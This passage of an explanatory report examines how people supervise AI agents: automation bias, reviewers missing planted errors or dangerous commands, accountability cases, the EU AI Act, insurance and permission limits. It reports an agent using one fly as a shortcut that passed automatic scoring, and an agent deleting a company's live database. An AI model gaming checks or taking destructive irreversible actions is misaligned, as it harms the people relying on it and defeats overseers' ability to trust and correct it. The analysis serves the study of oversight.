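| Why did it conclude "one year"? | The passage behind the claim, how it supports the claim and any assumption involved |
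| Which system did the work? | The versions of the model and the software, and their settings |
| Who accepted the result? | The reviewer's name, what she checked and changed, and the version she approved |

Ordinary logs cover some of this well, but *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that current records often show what an agent did without showing which sources support each claim, or how. The department also has to keep its own record of the review, because the agent's log ends when the memo is finished. Without that record, the new lawyer can't tell whether her predecessor checked the term and agreed with it or never looked at it.

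The assumption that the order form prevails is the easiest item to lose, because the agent may never have written it down. The playbook could require every memo to cite the clause that decides which document prevails. The agent would have to look for that clause before giving the term, and both the first reviewer and the new lawyer would have a passage to check.

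## How well people supervise agents

A lawyer can have the right clause in front of her and still approve a memo that misstates the contract's term. She may assume that the agent read the clause correctly, be on her fortieth approval of the day, or know too little about software contracts to see the problem. Companies rarely learn how often this happens, because nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. Researchers measure it by planting errors and counting how many people catch them.

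### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) credits a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey with the explanation that people give little attention to work that a machine seems to be handling. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A lawyer who copies a wrong contract term from an AI agent makes an error of commission. If she overlooks an unlimited liability clause because the agent didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission.

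*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The doctors given the flawed set ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

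That gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's advice was sound. If all the cases were equally hard, and the two groups did equally well on the unaltered ones, doctors in the flawed group were right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the errors. The comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

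Pathologists were harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the rate of misleading was above 7% when the AI was wrong.

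Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used specialists doing work that resembled their jobs. The trial in Pakistan is good evidence against this view because its participants were doctors making diagnoses, though their mistakes would not have harmed any patients.

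The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. Some may have noticed the errors but decided that fixing them wasn't worth the trouble.

### Errors that nothing points to

Reviewers are much better at catching an agent's mistakes when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it passed them but contained a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

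Many of these participants checked the code, but their checks were too generic to have exposed the defect. A lawyer does the same if she confirms that every quotation in a memo is genuine but never looks for a clause that would change the answer. Nobody could tell from the time she spent on the memo whether she had looked for such a clause.

Microsoft Research had seen something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent for several jobs at once. One job was to calculate a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a takeaway order, although the basket contained only two. The study was small, but the participants were familiar with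 agents, and the right answer was on the web page.

Court cases provide evidence from outside the laboratory. According to the Law Gazette (2026), a database kept by the data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 legal cases involving AI-invented material by 9 June 2026. David Howorth of the document company Avvoka, quoted in the same article, calls these the most obvious kind of AI error because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. The count doesn't give a detection rate because nobody counts the inventions that people catch before filing.

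### Approval by habit

Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. But a user who rejects 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, and would catch only 3% of the dangerous ones.

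Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study that measured how many dangerous requests people catch. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check that Anthropic offers as an alternative blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

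People may do better in real work than in this study. The testers were not protecting their own files, so a mistake would not have harmed them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who click fastest probably reach 50 requests soonest. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure for people, because it published the study to justify replacing human approval with its automated check. Even so, reviewers who caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6% would still miss most of them. Willison, who wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages, accepts that constant requests wear people down.

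Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people who click through many small requests may still read a plan. However, the gap doesn't directly measure attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

Many users have stopped answering the agent's small requests for approval. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approve certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

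### Carelessness or a better way of watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's instruction and stopping.

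Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also know which steps need attention. On this view, a lawyer supervises better when she stops approving every file the agent opens and instead watches for errors such as mistaking the buyer for the seller.

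The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still let 91% of turns run to the end. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected something, and 17% came from people who thought the agent was slow or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or give it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

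The comparison may also be between different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been bolder from the start.

People who stop approving each step probably lose little protection if they catch as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did. It is unclear whether watching works better, because Anthropic has not measured how many serious errors the watchers catch. Watching is a sensible choice when a late interruption can still put things right, as with a draft memo. It would not have saved PocketOS, whose agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would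 still take eight irreversible ones.

### Too much work for the time available

Reviewers also fail because agents produce work faster than people can read it. At the average speeds in the GDPval study, GPT-5 could complete about 107 tasks in an eight-hour day, while one professional could properly review four. A professional expected to approve all 107 would have about four and a half minutes for each.

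Reading the agents' logs also adds to a supervisor's work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read the messages.

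Like Agents A and B, real systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. In the pathology experiment, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments whether or not the experts had to hurry, but their estimates were less accurate under pressure. The researchers had too few such cases for more than a descriptive comparison. In interviews about their everyday use of AI, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry. Some knew they were doing it, while others noticed only after something had gone wrong.

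### Reviewers who can't judge the work or can't object

A reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a manager could not have seen the value of experience until the AI made a mistake.

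*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. A company that assigns its lowest-paid staff to check agents should therefore expect them to miss more errors than specialists would.

Other reviewers see the problem but have no power to act on it. A junior lawyer may doubt a memo when the sales director wants the contract signed that afternoon, and nobody has told her whether she may stop the signing. This failure is harder to measure because, if she keeps her doubts to herself, her approval will look like any other in the records.

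### *The Oversight Fallacy*

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. They attended meetings and recorded how the scientists inspected the agents' results, logs and failures.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the range the scientists had set as correct. A less typical fly would have led to a wrong answer. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

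Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a simple graph of the left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so he could see at once if something basic had gone wrong. But the graph could still look plausible if every label were attached to the wrong video frame. An agent could make this error when passing data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one.

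Passi and Singh conclude that to supervise an agent, a person must know what it can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. In the systems they studied, developers put most of their effort into intervention, such as pause buttons and approval requests, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The person then appears to be in charge without being able to supervise the agent, and may take the blame when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise, since people grow complacent when failures are rare.

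They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, to provide practical controls with guidance on using them, and to show each user only what matters for her task. Companies that deploy agents should secure the right to inspect records after an incident. They should also give supervisors time, training and authority, and make clear who can halt an agent or demand a rerun. Supervision should extend beyond the individual user to teams and the whole organisation.

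This evidence can show in detail how supervision fails, but not how often. It is also narrow, since most companies don't have scientists whose job is to examine an agent's work closely. The fly case is also an example of successful supervision, because experts with enough time found an error that the automatic scoring had missed. It supports the claim that adding a person to the process is not enough, but not the stronger claim that people can't supervise agents.

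### When imperfect review is worth having

A reviewer who misses most errors still catches some. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment to estimate how much work it takes to stop one dangerous command, assuming that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a user spends five seconds on each request.

| Dangerous requests caught | Requests read per catch | Time per catch |
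|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 5,900 | 8 hours |
| 13.6% (average) | 7,400 | 10 hours |
| 5% (after 50 requests) | 20,000 | 28 hours |

Spending ten hours to save a live database is reasonable, but spending them to save a scratch file is not. At the average rate, though, about six dangerous commands get through for each one the user stops. Weak review can also do harm if a company relies on it. A manager who believes that someone reads every request may give the agent access to more systems than she otherwise would.

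One way to make review more effective is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods known to reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate the problem, since the pathologists did this and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. The order may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after their own.

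A lawyer who formed a full opinion before reading the agent's memo would lose most of the time the agent saves. She could instead spend ten minutes writing down her answers to the questions that the other answers depend on, such as which document prevails and how long the contract lasts, and then open the memo. She would then notice a disagreement as easily as a programmer notices a failed test.

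Reviewers can also get help deciding where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy in tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

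The benefit depends on the warning light being accurate. Other models may easily recognise an error that a researcher has planted but make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. If they all misread the same clause, the lawyer will see a green light beside the wrong term and have even less reason to check it.

### Where future reviewers will come from

If experienced people are better at resisting wrong advice, companies need a supply of them. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the difficulty of maintaining that supply to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice supervisors need. Catalini and colleagues apply the same idea to AI when they warn of a shortage of people who can check agents' work.

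Juniors might learn by checking the agent's work instead, but reading a good answer teaches less than working one out. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Senior staff may lose some of their skill too. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their own coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote all the code.

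In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first step of the argument, that companies are looking for fewer juniors. They studied 34.8 million US job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. They estimated each company's exposure to AI agents by measuring how closely its share price moved with growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. They then compared companies before and after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025.

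Before the release, more exposed companies advertised jobs at about the same rate as others. In the six months after it, a company one standard deviation more exposed than another had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements. Growth was 4.54% lower for non-senior jobs and 4.87% lower for jobs that required less than six years' experience. Senior jobs had no statistically significant decline, and the difference between senior and non-senior jobs was statistically significant.

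However, "non-senior" includes most mid-career jobs as well as trainee jobs, because senior titles made up only about 11% of the advertisements. Advertisements are also not the same as hires, and a company can advertise less because fewer people leave. The measure of exposure is based on what investors did, not on how much a company used agents, so another factor that affected both share prices and hiring could explain part of the result.

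The paper also doesn't measure skill or training. A company that hires 5% fewer juniors could train the rest as well as before, and would have only slightly fewer experts later. Another could hire as many juniors as ever but let agents do all the routine reading, and end up with senior lawyers who have never reviewed a contract alone. Job advertisements would show a change at the first company but not at the second, where the loss of skill would be greater. If it takes ten years to become a very experienced reviewer, neither company would see the full effect before 2036.

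A legal department could protect itself by having juniors review some contracts by hand before they see the agent's memo. This would give the juniors practice and produce an independent opinion to compare with the agent's. But the department would have to pay for hours the agent was supposed to save, and keep paying for years before the juniors were experienced enough to catch what the agent missed.

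## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Some errors get past every reviewer, and then a customer, client or court wants to know who is responsible. Accountability requires an identifiable party who had control over the outcome, can explain it, can be sanctioned and can pay for the harm. A lawyer who reviews a contract by hand and her employer meet all four conditions between them, but when an agent does the review, the conditions are spread over more parties.

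| | Control | Explanation | Sanction | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses the steps, within its permissions | Can produce an account, which may be false | Has no licence, job or money to lose | None |
| Developer | Trains the model and sets its default safeguards | Knows how it built the model, but not what the company wanted from this contract | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers | Has the money, but usually limits its liability by contract |
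| Company using the agent | Decides the task, the permissions and the amount of checking | Good, if it kept records | Lawsuits, fines, lost clients | Its own assets and any insurance |
| Reviewer | Only what she has the time, skill and authority to change | Can say what she checked | Licence, job, reputation | Little |

The company comes closest to meeting every condition. The reviewer adds a personal stake, since a lawyer who can lose her licence has a strong reason to reject a bad memo.

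The need for someone to answer for mistakes can keep a human signature on work even where the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. If an agent misreads 1% of contracts and a company's lawyers misread 3%, a lawyer who reviews the agent's memos may remove few errors, and may add some by overruling correct conclusions. But her signature still gives the board someone to question, brings the work under the rules of her profession, and helps the company show that it took care if somebody sues. A lower error rate doesn't remove these reasons, but it does make it tempting to keep the signature and cut the time she spends reading.

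### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

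Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the company responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

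The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's reply to Moffatt, although no employee had approved the reply. A company can therefore be held accountable even when no human reviewed what its chatbot said. But the claim succeeded because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a company with records of regular testing might have had a better defence. The decision offers little guidance on how much testing would be enough, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used.

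### Invented citations in court

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for its contents. Damien Charlotin's database of cases involving AI-invented material had grown to 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material (*AI Hallucination Cases*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

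The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But the recent figures will probably rise as he adds older cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October, and about six weeks later there were 150 more. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so some of those added must have been older.

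Vaquill also counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer, and 116 of these recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. The dollar figures include fines and orders to pay the other side's legal costs.

A typical fine gives lawyers only a weak reason to check. If checking the citations in a filing takes two hours at $300 an hour, skipping it saves $600. A $3,000 penalty outweighs that saving only if the chance of incurring it is above 20%. Losing the right to practise, or being named in a public ruling, is probably a stronger deterrent. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge recently barred a California lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

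Courts also punish lawyers for not being open about AI mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the rulings that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and based his finding of bad faith on their evasions and false statements. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

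### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. An outside researcher noticed the errors (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Emails released by the department show that it put the allegations to Deloitte after a media enquiry and demanded an answer the same day.

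Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value, according to CFO Dive. The department said the corrected version kept the substance of the review. In a letter of apology signed by its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter did not name any individual reviewer.

Deloitte met all the conditions of accountability to some extent, since it controlled the work, admitted what went wrong, suffered public embarrassment and returned some money. But none of this helped the department find the errors. A client that pays a well-known firm partly for its name may check a report less than it would check the same report from an AI company.

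These three cases concern text, but when an agent acts, more companies may share control. An agent deleted PocketOS's live database using an access token that PocketOS had created. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the hosting. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a car-rental business that lost bookings would claim against PocketOS, which had sold it the service. PocketOS would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers, each of which could point to a safeguard missing at another company.

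### What professional rules require

Lawyers in the United States already had duties to be competent, to supervise others and to be honest with courts. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI (GAI). Vaquill quotes the opinion's requirement that managing lawyers "must establish clear policies regarding the law firm's permissible use of GAI". The opinion is advisory, and each state's courts and bar set the binding rules.

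Under Opinion 512, how much of an AI tool's work lawyers must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. This would let a department check less as it gathers evidence about its agent, although accurate summaries don't prove that the agent can judge whether an indemnity is acceptable.

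Court filings get stricter treatment. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 state court rule that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A federal appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Buying a specialist tool doesn't transfer the duty to its maker. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool from Thomson Reuters, and the court warned that errors are possible even with tools from trusted suppliers.

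Other professions have similar expectations. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that accountants should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. This is a sensible starting point for an untested agent. But a firm eventually checks a good new hire less, and the comparison leaves open when it can do the same with an agent.

### The EU AI Act

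*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system at their workplace.

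Neither set of duties had begun to apply to high-risk systems by December 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the Act began to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October.

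Most of the office work that companies give to agents isn't on the list:

| Use of an agent | High-risk? | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping to decide who gets promoted | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing whether a person can get credit | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Reviewing a supplier's contract, writing code or drafting a market report | Not normally | No date |

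The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example of a high-risk use. Some listed uses can be exempt from the rules, for instance if the system only does preparatory work, but Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that this exception never applies to systems that profile people. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a hiring system may still be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision, when the system's output heavily influences who advances.

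Companies still have some duties in the meantime. EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as rejecting a job applicant. The AI Act also requires every organisation that uses AI to take measures to support its staff's learning about AI. Before the July amendment weakened this rule, organisations had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. A legal department in Paris can still let an agent review supplier contracts unsupervised without breaching Article 14, now or in 2028. Its reasons for supervising the agent will come from professional rules, its contracts and the money it could lose.

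### Contracts and insurance

A company that loses money through a bad memo may try to recover it from the agent's supplier. Software suppliers commonly refuse to guarantee accurate output, and cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the department pays $30,000 a year for its agent, and the misread contract term costs it $180,000. Under such a cap, the department would bear $150,000 of the loss even if it proved that the supplier was at fault. Anthropic also advises that attorneys review everything its legal add-on produces, which makes it harder for a customer to argue that it was entitled to rely on an unchecked memo.

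Human advisers limit their liability too. According to the footer of Deloitte's apology, a professional-standards scheme limits what the firm has to pay. The difference is that clients can usually expect a professional to accept some responsibility for being careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes developers liable for some harm that defects cause. It covers individuals for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. It doesn't cover companies' losses, such as the cost of two extra years of software bought because of an agent's mistake.

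Insurance may cover some of the losses that the contract doesn't, depending on who bears them. Professional liability insurance generally pays when a client makes a claim against an adviser. It could cover a law firm that gave a client the faulty memo, but would not normally cover a company whose own legal department made the mistake.

Some insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mostly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the exclusions matter more for a chatbot that defames someone than for a faulty contract memo. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to claims arising from any use of AI. A law firm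 with such a clause could lose its cover for a memo because an agent wrote the first draft.

Other insurers sell cover made for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If an agent was right 95% of the time at the assessment and later fell to 85%, the policy might pay, but it would not cover the original 5% of errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties its insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. Insurers that sell such cover have a reason to find out how reliable an agent is, because they lose money if they misjudge it.

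### Paying for errors instead of looking for them

If a company can estimate what errors cost, it may do better to pay for some of them than to check everything. Leaving aside legal duties, checking a piece of work is worthwhile if:

cost of checking < error rate × detection rate × average loss per error

Suppose a review of a small contract costs $150, the agent gets 2% of contracts wrong, the reviewer finds 70% of the errors, and each error costs $5,000. Checking prevents an average loss of $70 per contract, less than half of what it costs. Over 1,000 contracts a year, the department would lose $100,000 to errors if it checked nothing. If it checked everything, it would spend $150,000 on reviews and still lose $30,000 to missed errors.

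A large company could easily absorb a $100,000 loss, and could set the money aside in advance. This is the best economic argument for supervising less, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the agent more. The argument holds only if the company bears the losses, rather than its customers or suppliers.

The calculation also needs data that few companies have. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one job in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 jobs in a row without such an error. A company that handles 1,000 contracts a year would need three years, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model several times. Public records don't provide an error rate either. Charlotin's database shows how often courts discuss invented material, but nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. And 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool, so an insurer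 couldn't use those entries to charge more for worse tools.

Linked errors are a bigger obstacle. If the 2% of errors are independent, the department will usually have between 11 and 29 a year, so the cost is easy to budget for. Suppose instead that the agent normally makes no errors, but once in 15 years an update causes it to misread a common clause in 300 contracts. The average loss is still $100,000 a year, but it all comes in one year as a $1.5 million bill. An insurer with hundreds of customers using the same model would receive all their claims together, so spreading the risk among them would help much less than it does with office fires.

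Human review can limit the damage from such failures even when it catches few individual errors. A lawyer who finds only one in ten of the misread clauses would probably notice the pattern long before the agent reached the 300th contract, and could stop the agent without having read every memo. The formula values each check only by the error it finds, so it understates the benefit of checking when errors are linked.

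### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, objected to this way of assigning responsibility in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame to protect the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators had to deal with failures in systems that gave them limited or confusing information.

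An agent's reviewer can easily end up in this position. If a lawyer has four and a half minutes per memo, she has little chance of finding an overlooked clause in an 80-page file. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment had less to read and still missed a plainly dangerous command. If the company later loses $180,000, the record will show that the lawyer approved the memo, but it may not show who decided how long she had to review it.

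The company normally pays for an agent's mistakes. Air Canada and Deloitte both answered for the work in their own names, and employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' mistakes. This protects the savings of the employee who reviewed the work, but not necessarily her job or reputation. People can also still blame someone junior to them. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer who had cited invented cases in a court filing falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, but did not have to serve most of it.

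Many of the people courts have punished did have control. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up each case before filing the brief, and nobody forced them to defend the invented cases afterwards. Elish's objection has little force against such sanctions, but much more when a reviewer could have found the error only by redoing the work.

The law can also require that supervisors have real control. Article 26 does this by requiring that they have competence, training, authority and support, so an employer that appointed a powerless reviewer would itself be in breach. But the rule won't apply until December 2027 and won't cover contract review. It also doesn't mention giving reviewers enough time, although a court might decide that "support" includes it.

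Holding only the company responsible would remove a safeguard, because a reviewer who could lose her licence may refuse a memo that the company would let through. This safeguard works only if she is able to refuse. A legal department could record how long each reviewer had, what she checked, who set the deadline and whether she could stop the signing. If the contract's term then turned out to be wrong, the general counsel would have to explain why she had allowed the reviewer four and a half minutes for 80 pages.

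## How organisations reduce supervision step by step

A general counsel can give reviewers more than four and a half minutes per memo by sending them fewer memos, provided the general counsel can tell which ones are safe to skip. Companies reduce the amount of review by limiting what an agent can do, passing only doubtful cases to a person, auditing a random sample, or having another AI system check the work. They can then relax the rules for an agent with a good record.

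### Permissions and reversible actions

The department starts by listing the actions the agent needs to take for its job and which of them someone could undo. The contract agent needs to read the contract store and save draft memos, but not to delete files or send contracts for signature. The agent can then act freely within those limits and ask before doing anything irreversible. The department can also make more actions reversible, for instance by keeping old versions of every file or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

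By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands on the user's machine, but it needs approval for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within these limits and needed no approval.

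Products also have rules for when an agent should ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model fills routine gaps from context and can keep working while it waits for an answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. A contract agent following this rule would guess a missing postcode but wait for a missing price. The model judges what is consequential, though, so a department would be wise to list what the agent must never guess, such as which document prevails in a conflict.

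Permission limits tend to fail because they annoy people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that someone has to configure each new capability. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Limits also don't prevent bad work that the agent has permission to produce, such as the memo with the wrong contract term, which was a draft in the right folder.

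### Passing on doubtful cases

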